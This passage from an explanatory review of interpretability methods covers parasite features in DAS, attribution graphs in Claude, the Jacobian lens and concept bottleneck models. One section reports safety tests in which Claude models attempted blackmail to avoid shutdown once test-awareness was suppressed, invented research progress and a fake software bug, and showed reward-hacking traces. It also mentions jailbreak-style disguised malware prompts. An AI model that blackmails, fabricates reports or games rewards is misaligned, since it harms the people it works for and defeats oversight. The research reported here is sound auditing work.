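Swapping *g* alone has no effect because the network ignores it, and swapping *n* alone has no effect because both sentences have the same value of *n*. But suppose a researcher swaps along the diagonal halfway between *g* and *n*, with the man as the base and the woman as the source. The difference between them is (2, 0), and the part along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this to the base gives (0, 0.5), so the network now outputs "are". The researcher has moved information about gender into the verb along a path that the network never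 uses.

That swap needs only a 45-degree rotation, so DAS could find it. But a rotation must use the same direction to read from the source and to write to the base, so in this example it can change *n* by at most half the distance between the two groups on *g*. If the groups were at −0.2 and 0.2 on *g*, the largest possible change would be 0.2, and the model would still output "is".

A general linear map can read along one direction and write along another. If *r* is the direction it reads and *w* the one it writes, the swap is

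*h* = *h*_b + (*r* · (*h*_s − *h*_b)) *w*

where *h*_b and *h*_s are the base and source activations and *r* · *w* must equal 1. With *r* = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 3), even the weak gender signal is enough. The difference of 0.4 adds 1.2 to *n*, which rises from −0.5 to 0.7. *Parasite Features* proves that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs into two groups, a different direction steers the output, and the groups are far enough apart and tight enough. For rotations, the paper proves a similar theorem with stricter conditions. In particular, the gap between the groups must be large compared with the distance that the swap has to cover.

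To test whether real models meet these conditions, the researchers used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activations, then applies a linear function to two of the coordinates. On the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, this map made gender control the verb much more strongly than a rotation did, although the rotation had some effect. On Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap using this map raised the odds of the intended verb about 17-fold, compared with 8-fold for the best rotation. On GPT-2 Medium, both raised the odds about 12-fold, so restricting the map to rotations gave no protection against the effect in that model.

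This mistake is harmless, as the paper acknowledges. Nobody would propose that gender determines verb number, and running the model normally would refute the idea, since the model says "is" after "the woman". A false explanation is more dangerous when the proposed algorithm is plausible and the model gives the right answers.

### A false carry

The carry in two-digit addition is such a case. Rotations failed to find it in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. For example, it could replace the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, making the model answer 81 instead of 91. A researcher who looked only at the score might conclude that Llama computes a carry in a form that rotations had missed.

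*Parasite Features* gives three reasons to doubt this. When the researchers plotted the two coordinates that the map had found, sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but moving along the other diagonal changed the answer by ten. When they applied the same procedure to a real rule, that singular subjects take singular verbs, the same direction separated the sentences and steered the verb. Deleting the two coordinates from the carry experiment lowered Llama's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues switched off in an earlier layer mattered far more.

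The most persuasive evidence came when the researchers trained new maps to make the carry change the answer by one, by two, and so on up to nine, which no sensible method of addition would do. Every map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Since the same procedure can make the carry add three to the answer, its success in making the carry add ten is little evidence that the explanation is right.

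These results do not prove that Llama has no carry. Networks can compensate for deleted parts, so a small drop in accuracy after a deletion is weak evidence that the part was unused. The paper also notes that Llama might encode a carry non-linearly, somewhere the map did not cover. But the experiments do show that this map's score should not count as evidence that Llama has a carry.

### An earlier dispute about illusions

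In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a special case of this problem, which they called an interpretability illusion. As *Parasite Features* summarises it, their example also combines two directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, like *g* above. The other can steer the output but is dormant, meaning that it has the same value on all normal inputs. Swapping values along a direction between the two activates the dormant one. Makelov and colleagues considered the resulting explanation unfaithful because it depends on a part of the activations that doesn't affect the rest of the network.

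Wu and colleagues replied that relying on an ignored direction is not in itself a fault. A later layer may use only part of the information that an earlier layer represents, so the direction that truly represents a concept can lie partly in the region that the later layer ignores. A correct swap would then involve that region too. They also argued that the illusions might come from particular ways of evaluating a swap, and that calling them illusions depends on how one defines causality. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the original paper and the reply.

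The reply is a good answer to the objection that any use of an ignored direction is suspect. It doesn't defend the rule about gender and verbs, because *Parasite Features* raises a different objection. The explanation is false because the network doesn't use the direction that separates the inputs to set the steering direction. This is true even if the network uses both directions, since it may use the first for something else, such as choosing between "he" and "she".

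That charge depends on what counts as "unrelated" directions, which the paper defines only informally. It suggests that two directions are unrelated if they stand for unrelated things in the training data, or if moving along one does not affect how the other steers the output. Gender and verb number clearly meet the first condition, but a carry and an increase of ten do not, because a carry should add ten. The case against the carry therefore rests on the geometry, the deletion and the absurd controls.

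### Two accounts of the same circuit

Even a faithful swap may fit more than one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, which Sutter and colleagues cite, Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with several parts of it. Neither result depends on a map that joins unrelated directions.

Some of this variety is harmless. Geiger and colleagues point out in their account of computational explanation that one program can be correctly described as stochastic gradient descent, as the Adam version of it, and as Adam with a particular learning rate. These descriptions differ only in how much detail they give.

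Other accounts conflict, as in an example that Geiger and colleagues use for a different purpose. A circuit that solves the equality puzzle can be explained in more than one way. In one account, its middle variables are *L*, whether the left pair matches, and *R*, whether the right pair matches, and the circuit then compares them. In another, the middle variables are *L* and the final answer *A*, which the last step only copies. If *L* is true, *R* equals *A*, and if *L* is false, *R* is the opposite of *A*, so each pair of variables determines the other. An invertible map can therefore turn one account into the other, although they differ on whether the circuit has already computed the answer by the middle.

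Restricting the map helps here. If 1 stands for true and −1 for false, then *R* = *L* × *A*. No rotation or other linear map can compute a product, so if a layer contains only the two numbers *L* and *R*, a rotation will not find *A* there. But a large network may have room for all three. The best account then depends on which of them the later layers use, and a single high score for *L* doesn't show which, because *L* appears in both accounts.

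### Which defences work?

Philosophers of mind faced a version of this problem long before DAS. Early theories held that a physical system runs a program if some mapping turns the system's states into the program's states in the right order. Geiger and colleagues describe how "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to meet. A stone warming in the sun passes through a series of states, and someone free to label those states in any way could make the series match the steps of a program. David Chalmers responded that the system must also have parts whose causal relations match those of the program.

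Geiger and colleagues make that requirement exact using interventions:

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

*L* is the low-level system, such as a network, and *H* is the high-level algorithm. The function τ translates states of *L* into states of *H*, and ω translates the interventions. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. This requirement rules out labels that fit only what the stone happened to do, but not the map with the table of answers, which passes for every swap between real inputs. Geiger and colleagues accept that looser maps allow too many claims about what a system represents. They think the best way to approach the question of which maps to allow is through generalisation and prediction. They also connect representation to use, because what an internal state represents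 depends partly on what causes it and what it affects.

Limiting the map to rotations works well against the problem the theorem raises, because a rotation can't store a table of answers. It works less well against parasite features, as the result for GPT-2 Medium shows. The limit also needs a justification, because neural networks are non-linear and there is evidence that they encode some concepts non-linearly. A researcher who assumes linear encoding to run the test can't then use the result to show that the encoding is linear.

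Testing generalisation is a better way to detect memorised answers. When Sutter and colleagues trained their reversible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was low. Testing on new sentences with familiar names had not revealed the problem, so the test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a relevant way.

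Parasite features can pass even this stricter test. In another experiment from *Parasite Features*, the researchers gave Llama descriptions such as "The movie was excellent and pleasant" and asked for the sentiment. They trained a map that made the topic control the answer, with entertainment leading to "positive" and food to "negative". They then tested it on nouns and adjectives not used in training, such as "concert", "breakfast" and "impressive". Swaps between topics still made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other one. The false explanation generalises to the new words because a direction that separates films from meals also separates concerts from breakfasts.

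Testing whether the network uses a feature, for example by deleting the false carry, addresses parasites more directly. But this test can miss a component that the intact model does use, because a backup can hide its loss, as happens in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. The test is also unavailable when the model does not perform the supposed task at all, as with gender and verb number. Predicting the model's errors, as Huang and colleagues did, might be a useful alternative, since there is no reason to expect a parasite to be wrong when the model's answer is wrong. But Llama makes so few mistakes in two-digit addition that such a test would need many sums.

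### Better controls

An IIA score combines two requirements: the output should change when the variable changes (sensitivity) and stay the same when it doesn't (invariance). Reporting these separately would expose a location with no influence on the answer, since it would be fully invariant but not sensitive. It would not necessarily expose a map that makes a variable control an output it doesn't control in the original model. The training data for the gender experiment already included same-gender pairs, where the swap should have left the verb unchanged, and the researchers still found maps that made gender control the verb.

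Testing more swaps can show that an intervention works reliably on a particular kind of input, but it can't show that the explanation is right, because an intervention can also work when the explanation is wrong. For example, if 1,000 randomly chosen swaps all succeed, a researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such swaps would fail, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

Controls in which the method should find nothing are more informative. Researchers can run the same search on an untrained network, or for an effect that no sensible algorithm would have, such as a carry that adds three. If the search succeeds, a high score for the real hypothesis is weak evidence. They can also build a network whose algorithm they know and add a neuron that records gender but has no outgoing connections. A method that reports a link from that neuron to the verb is wrong. A method that passes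 could still fail on a larger model, where nobody can check its answer against a known algorithm.

Simpler searches also leave less room for error. Chang and colleagues, who locate variables by optimal transport, use separate data to find candidate locations, adjust the swap and test it. On multiple-choice questions, their version without a trained rotation came within 3.5 percentage points of DAS, which gives some reassurance that the variable there was not an artifact of DAS. However, their method tunes the strength of each swap, and a linear map can create a parasite by amplifying a weak signal. They call the result an "intervention handle" and say that a high IIA supports a match on the tested pairs but does not prove that the algorithm describes the network.

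### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues' sorting of claims by Pearl's three levels offers a way to state such results without overclaiming. Applied to the carry in Llama, it separates claims that researchers could easily run together:

| Claim | Level | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The activations show whether a sum has a carry | Association | Supported: the two kinds of sum separate cleanly |
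| Swapping two particular coordinates changes the answer by ten | Intervention | Supported for two-digit sums |
| Llama relies on those coordinates when it adds | Intervention | Doubtful: deleting them hardly matters |
| Llama answered 91 to 27 + 64 because it computed a carry there, and would otherwise have answered 81 | Counterfactual | Not established |

The second and third claims are at the same one of Pearl's levels but need different interventions. Swapping the coordinates shows how they can affect the output, whereas deleting them tests whether the normal computation needs them. Identifying the level alone would not have exposed the false carry, so a researcher also has to specify which intervention supports the claim.

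A flexible map could make the skin-cancer classifier appear to rely on rulers when it does not, by joining a direction that detects rulers to an unrelated one that raises the malignancy score. Adding a ruler to the photograph would expose the mistake. If the malignancy score does not change, the classifier is not using the ruler in that photograph, however high the IIA. This check works only for things that someone can edit in the input, which rules out the carry in 27 + 64 because nobody can change it without also changing the digits.

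## What have causal methods shown about the largest language models?

Most of what a commercial chatbot does has no textbook account like the one for addition, so researchers rarely have a causal model to start from. Some developers instead break the network's activity into parts that a person can name, use the connections between those parts to guess at a mechanism, and then intervene to test the guess. Anthropic has published detailed examples from its own Claude models. Outsiders can question Claude, but they can't change its activations without its weights.

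### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They begin by training a substitute for the network's MLP blocks. The substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, is a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a set of activations, whereas a transcoder takes what goes into a block and predicts what comes out, so its features stand in for a step of the computation. If *x*_ℓ is the input at layer ℓ, the features there are

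*a*_ℓ = JumpReLU(*W*_enc *x*_ℓ)

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The predicted output of the block at layer ℓ adds up contributions from the features in that layer and all earlier ones:

*ŷ*_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} *W*_dec(k→ℓ) *a*_k

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from October 2024, had 30 million features. On average, 235 were active on each token (a word or part of a word).

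Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder produces a "replacement model" that copies the original poorly. In tests on a smaller 18-layer research model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's in only 50% of cases, though the tests left out tokens that the original predicted very confidently. The researchers therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt. They add whatever the transcoder missed as "error nodes" and hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on earlier words, at their original values. The corrected copy gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but it may use a different mechanism to produce it.

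With attention fixed, the features affect one another linearly. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight *a*_s · *w*_st, which is the activity of *s* times the strength of the connection, and the input to *t* is the sum of its incoming edges. Together, the edges form an attribution graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the possible next words. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers remove the nodes that have the least influence on the output, summed over all paths. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

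### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph suggested that the model partly reaches the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, and partly uses a memorised link between the two cities. On the two-step path, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin".

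The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested this path by changing activations in Claude itself:

| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
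| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

Lindsey and colleagues took the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. The answer "Sacramento" is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce it. They also settled their labels and groups before measuring any effects. However, they suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which is a more extreme change than an interchange intervention. Some of the agreement with the graph is also automatic, because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final answer.

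Graphs also help explain the missing carry. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The account is better at predicting which part of the answer will change than what the new digit will be.

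### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they say even these examples capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The error nodes give one measure of how much a graph leaves unexplained. In an example graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt. The other 39% came from error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. Small gaps compound along a path. If a fifth of the input is unexplained at each step, only 64% remains explained after two steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably harder to explain this way, since its transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the smaller model.

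Coverage can be worst on the prompts an auditor most needs to trace, such as the strange ones people often write to get around a model's safeguards. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the request.

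The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't explain how those patterns form. For example, when a multiple-choice question asks what year the Second World War ended, Claude picks option B, 1945. The graph shows that Claude responds to a signal marking B as correct, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

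A graph can also be wrong about the parts it covers. When Ameisen and colleagues removed one feature and measured the effect on another, the effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores. Changes to the replacement model and to the original had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew rapidly over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable about neighbouring steps than about long chains of steps.

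Anthropic estimated that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours each, one person would need more than seven working weeks to study 100 prompts and, at the success rate above, would get satisfying explanations for about 25 of them. The transcoder must also be trained once beforehand. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with two billion weights, and about 3,800 hours for one with nine billion and a larger set of features.

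Other researchers can at least try the method on models whose weights are public. Anthropic (2025) released software for this in May 2025. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internal workings of models, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

### Google DeepMind's doubts about sparse features

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used in training. Linear probes on the raw activations did better than probes on sparse-autoencoder features and needed less compute. The team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool. The probe results, together with sparse autoencoders' poor scores on MIB, make it hard to argue that sparse features are the best way to detect or manipulate a concept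 that researchers already have in mind.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the poor results on classification and steering, but they use sparse features to build graphs. The parts of a graph must be ones that people can name and whose effects on one another they can follow, while a detector only has to be accurate. Later in 2025, Kenny Peng and colleagues made a related argument, that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Google DeepMind researchers also took part in the replications of attribution graphs, so the company's change of priorities was not a rejection of the whole approach.

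The features are still imperfect units. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because the transcoder had split "say 'during'" into several more specific features. Larger transcoders miss less of the computation but seemed to make this splitting worse.

### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) avoid a trained dictionary in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. For every token in the model's vocabulary, they look for the direction in a layer's activations that makes the model more likely to say that token, either immediately or later. They calculate

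*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t

where *h*_ℓ,t is the activation vector at layer ℓ and position *t*, and *h*_final,t′ is the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how far a small change in the first moves the second. Averaging over 1,000 texts brings out effects that hold in many contexts. Multiplying *J*_ℓ by the matrix that converts the last layer into word scores gives one direction per token. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

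It can be used to read activations or to change them. For reading, the researchers list the tokens with the highest scores. To exchange two concepts, they put the two directions into a matrix *V* and compute

*h*′ = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*), with *c* = *V*⁺*h*

Here *V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *V*, which extracts the two coordinates *c*, and σ swaps them. The formula resembles the one for DAS, but the directions are not trained to make a particular swap succeed. This makes the spurious pathways that a search for directions can create less likely.

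One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8", by comparing it with a direct swap of the two answers. The "spider" swap took effect at an earlier depth in the network, by a median of about 17 percent, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number.

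They also tested whether these directions have a special role. They averaged activations to get a separate representation of each intermediate concept, then split it into a part that a few lens directions could express and the rest. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest worked in 28% of them, and in only 6% when the researchers kept that swap from altering the lens directions later in the model.

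The method misses a good deal. Swapping one country, month, animal or number for another succeeded in 76 of 192 attempts across 16 kinds of question, and in 101 when the swaps were made at double strength. Number swaps did badly, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens has the wrong directions for them. The basic lens also has no direction for a concept that takes more than one token to write.

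### Concepts that are present but unused

Tests on Spanish passages separated correlation from cause most clearly. The lens showed "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage or detect a switch to another language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" made the model name French as the language and changed its example of an author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. Results on eight passages followed the same pattern. The readouts alone would have given an auditor no reason to think that the concept mattered for only some of the tasks.

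Several of the paper's most striking findings rest on readouts alone. In a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, "reward" and "bias" appeared even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but they never appeared in a comparison model without that training. Such readouts are useful for screening, but they do not show that the two concepts influence the answers. When Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, "damn" appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% before the model was trained as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model registering its failure, but say they have not shown that the failure causes "damn" to appear.

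Independent checks are still limited. Anthropic's paper compares its findings with a theory of human consciousness in which the brain broadcasts a small amount of information to many specialised processes, though the causal results on Claude don't depend on whether that comparison is right. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, comment on the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Anthropic was still revising the paper during their exchanges, partly in response to their questions, so their role was closer to review than replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

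### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

These interventions are useful in safety testing because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. The lens showed "leverage" as the model read about the affair, but also "fake" and "fictional".

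Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these last two words and for related ones such as "simulation" and "benchmark", then ran six versions of the test 30 times each. The model said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), up from none. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so suspecting a test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

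This is interventional evidence about a production model. However, seeing no blackmail in 180 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, and the runs came from only six prompts. The removed words also included "scenario" and "experiment", which have uses beyond suspecting a test, so the change may have affected the model's reasoning about hypothetical situations more generally.

Anthropic had already included similar evidence in its pre-release assessment of Sonnet 4.5. The system card, a safety report published with the model in September 2025, described experiments in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour then became more common.

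Other audit evidence is only correlational. Gurnee and colleagues revisited a case from the Opus 4.5 system card in which the model received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented research progress. The lens showed "fake" and "injection", a term for instructions hidden in outside text. The researchers conclude that the model left out the results because it had recognised a trick, but their evidence for this case is a readout. In a transcript from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one. "Panic" and "fake" appeared in the readout before the model had written anything about deception. Such readouts can direct an auditor to a suspicious passage, but their absence doesn't rule out misbehaviour. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised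 misbehaviour might bypass these representations altogether.

None of these experiments documents a release decision based on evidence from inside the model. The case studies do not specify what result would have delayed or stopped a release, and choosing one would be difficult. For example, the 7% blackmail rate comes from an altered version of Sonnet 4.5 that no customer uses. To set a threshold from that rate, a developer would have to know how often the unaltered model, in real use, does not represent its situation as a possible test.

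## Do models that decide through named concepts really use those concepts?

Researchers who look for a concept such as "spider" in Claude have to find it after training and then show that it affects the answer. A concept bottleneck model is meant to make that search unnecessary. One of its layers has a number for each concept on a list that people chose beforehand, and the model computes its answer from those numbers alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its current form, although similar systems for recognising faces and animals date from 2009.

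The model has two parts. A concept predictor *g*, usually a large neural network, turns the input *x* into concept values *ĉ* = *g*(*x*). An answer layer *f*, often small enough to read, turns those values into an answer *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*). Each training example includes the input, its true concepts *c* and the right answer *y*. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

| Training | Concept predictor minimises | Answer layer minimises |
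| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | *L*_C(*g*(*x*), *c*) | *L*_Y(*f*(*c*), *y*), using true concepts |
| Sequential | *L*_C(*g*(*x*), *c*) | *L*_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*), using predicted concepts once *g* is fixed |
| Joint | *L*_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ·*L*_C(*g*(*x*), *c*) | The same sum, at the same time |

*L*_C measures errors in the concepts and *L*_Y errors in the answer. With λ near 0, joint training produces an ordinary network whose middle layer need not represent the concepts. With a very large λ, joint training approaches sequential training.

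### Correcting a crest

Suppose a model has to recognise the males of three bird species from three attributes. Cardinals have red plumage and a crest, scarlet tanagers have red plumage and black wings, and phainopeplas have a crest and black wings. The answer layer adds the value of each attribute the species has and subtracts the value of the one it lacks. Given a photograph of a tanager, the concept predictor outputs 0.9 for red plumage, 0.8 for a crest (perhaps because of a twig behind the head) and 0.7 for black wings:

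| Species | Score | Score with the crest set to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cardinal | 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.7 = 1.0 | 0.9 + 0 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| Tanager | 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.7 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0 + 0.7 = 1.6 |
| Phainopepla | −0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 0.6 | −0.9 + 0 + 0.7 = −0.2 |

The model answers "cardinal". A user can see from the sums that the crest is responsible, and setting the crest's value to 0 changes the answer to "tanager". This is an intervention on the model's value for the crest, not on the bird, a difference Koh and colleagues stress. A model could use a swollen knee as evidence of arthritis even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis, and correcting its value for swelling could still improve its answer.

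### Two hundred species

The standard test is CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. The original attribute labels were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. The resulting labels depend only on the species. High concept accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because a network could recognise the species first and then fill in its usual attributes, including those of parts the photograph doesn't show.

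Their results are now mainly of historical interest, since the image network they used, Inception-v3, is an old one:

| Model | Wrong species | Wrong concepts | Wrong species on changed backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 3.4% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 3.4% | 49.6% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probes) | 62.7% |

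For the last column, Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The bottlenecks did better than the ordinary network because many species share each attribute, so an attribute is less tied to any one background. But the bottlenecks still got almost half of the birds wrong, and the researchers don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to give the same protection.

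They also simulated corrections by a user who always knows the true attributes. Correcting whole groups of attributes at once, such as all the wing colours, raised accuracy, though a large gain required correcting several groups. The independent model benefited most because its answer layer had learned from true values. Real users make mistakes, so these results are optimistic.

Corrections can also hurt performance. In the same paper's other task, grading knee X-rays, a joint model with a small λ did slightly worse when the true concept values replaced its predicted ones. Its answer layer had learned to use values that did not match the concepts they were named after.

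### What 0.73 can reveal

Suppose a bottleneck has only one concept, "red plumage", and has to distinguish cardinals from scarlet tanagers. Both are red, so the concept's true value is 1 for every bird and can't separate the two species. But the concept predictor outputs a probability, which might be 0.95 for cardinals and 0.73 for tanagers, because a tanager's black wings leave less red to see. An answer layer that outputs "tanager" whenever the probability is below 0.84 will then always be right, but only because the concept that is supposed to represent redness also carries information about the wings.

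This is concept leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it, task leakage, by the inequality

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. If the two species are equally common, the true concept reveals 0 bits about the species and the predicted one reveals 1 bit, which is everything there is to know. Leakage can also occur between concepts, when the predicted values of two concepts reveal more about each other than the true values do.

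The explanation "tanager, because of the red plumage" is then misleading, since cardinals are just as red. Correction also fails, because a user who sees that the bird is red and changes the red-plumage value from 0.73 to 1 turns a right answer into a wrong one.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to passing the answer layer probabilities instead of yes-or-no values. In sequential and joint training, the layer can learn a cutoff such as 0.84. In independent training, it receives only zeros and ones, so it cannot learn one.

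Complete labels for the listed concepts do not prevent leakage. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describe an experiment with images of simple shapes. Researchers trained a concept predictor with labels for shape and size while every shape was in the centre, then froze it. They then moved the shapes and trained a second classifier to predict whether each was nearer the top right or the bottom left corner, using only the first model's shape and size values. The classifier did better than chance, although a shape's type and size do not depend on its position.

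### Measuring leakage and removing it

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, using concepts that an automatic procedure had discovered. A score of 0 means that the predicted concepts carry no more information than the true ones:

| Design | Leakage about the answer | Leakage between concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding (a vector for each concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
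| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

These figures come from one training run per design, so small differences may be due to chance. The higher scores for concept embeddings fit an argument in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that richer representations tend to amplify leakage. The energy-based model scores almost 0 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low leakage score is not evidence that a model uses its concepts.

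The scores also depend on how researchers estimate the information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the choice of classifier affected how stable their measure was. They tested it mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the amount of leakage.

The simplest remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the answer layer. According to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), this prevents leakage but reduces accuracy somewhat. Some leakage can still remain. If the concept predictor gave tanagers 0.45 for red plumage, rounding it to 0 would still separate them from cardinals. However, anyone checking the concepts could see that the 0 is wrong, whereas 0.73 looks like a reasonable answer.

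Koh and colleagues' results show roughly how much preventing leakage lowers accuracy. The independent bottleneck misidentified about four more birds in every hundred than the joint one. Leakage may not explain all of this difference, because joint training also made the concept predictions slightly more accurate. The loss of accuracy should be greatest when the list omits something the task needs, as in the example with only red plumage. Some designs therefore add a second route from the image to the answer, *f*(*ĉ*, ψ(*x*)), where ψ(*x*) can contain any information from the image. This recovers accuracy but gives up the main advantage of a bottleneck, since a user who corrects the crest prediction can't tell whether the second route is still responding to the crest in the image.

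### When a name means the same thing to both sides

Marconato and colleagues define in causal terms when a model's concept matches a person's. They imagine a user with a set of knobs, each controlling one property that the user understands, and a display of the model's concept values. The user turns one knob at a time and watches the display. If the user can tell which value corresponds to which knob, they can give both the same name.

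Let *G*ᵢ be the properties and *M*ⱼ the model's values. The two are aligned if

*M*ⱼ = μⱼ(*G*_π(j), *N*ⱼ)

where π(*j*) picks out the property that belongs to value *j*, *N*ⱼ is independent noise, and two conditions hold. First, as long as *G*_π(j) is fixed, *M*ⱼ stays the same even when someone forces the other properties to change. Second, as *G*_π(j) increases, *M*ⱼ on average always rises or always falls.

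The value of 0.73 violates the first condition, because changing the colour of the wings would change the value for red plumage. A "size" value that is 2 for small birds, 3 for medium ones and 1 for large ones would violate the second. It depends only on size, so it counts as disentangled, but a user adjusting it would struggle to make sense of it. Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement is equivalent to the first condition, so it isn't enough for a shared meaning. They also show that aligned concepts cannot leak.

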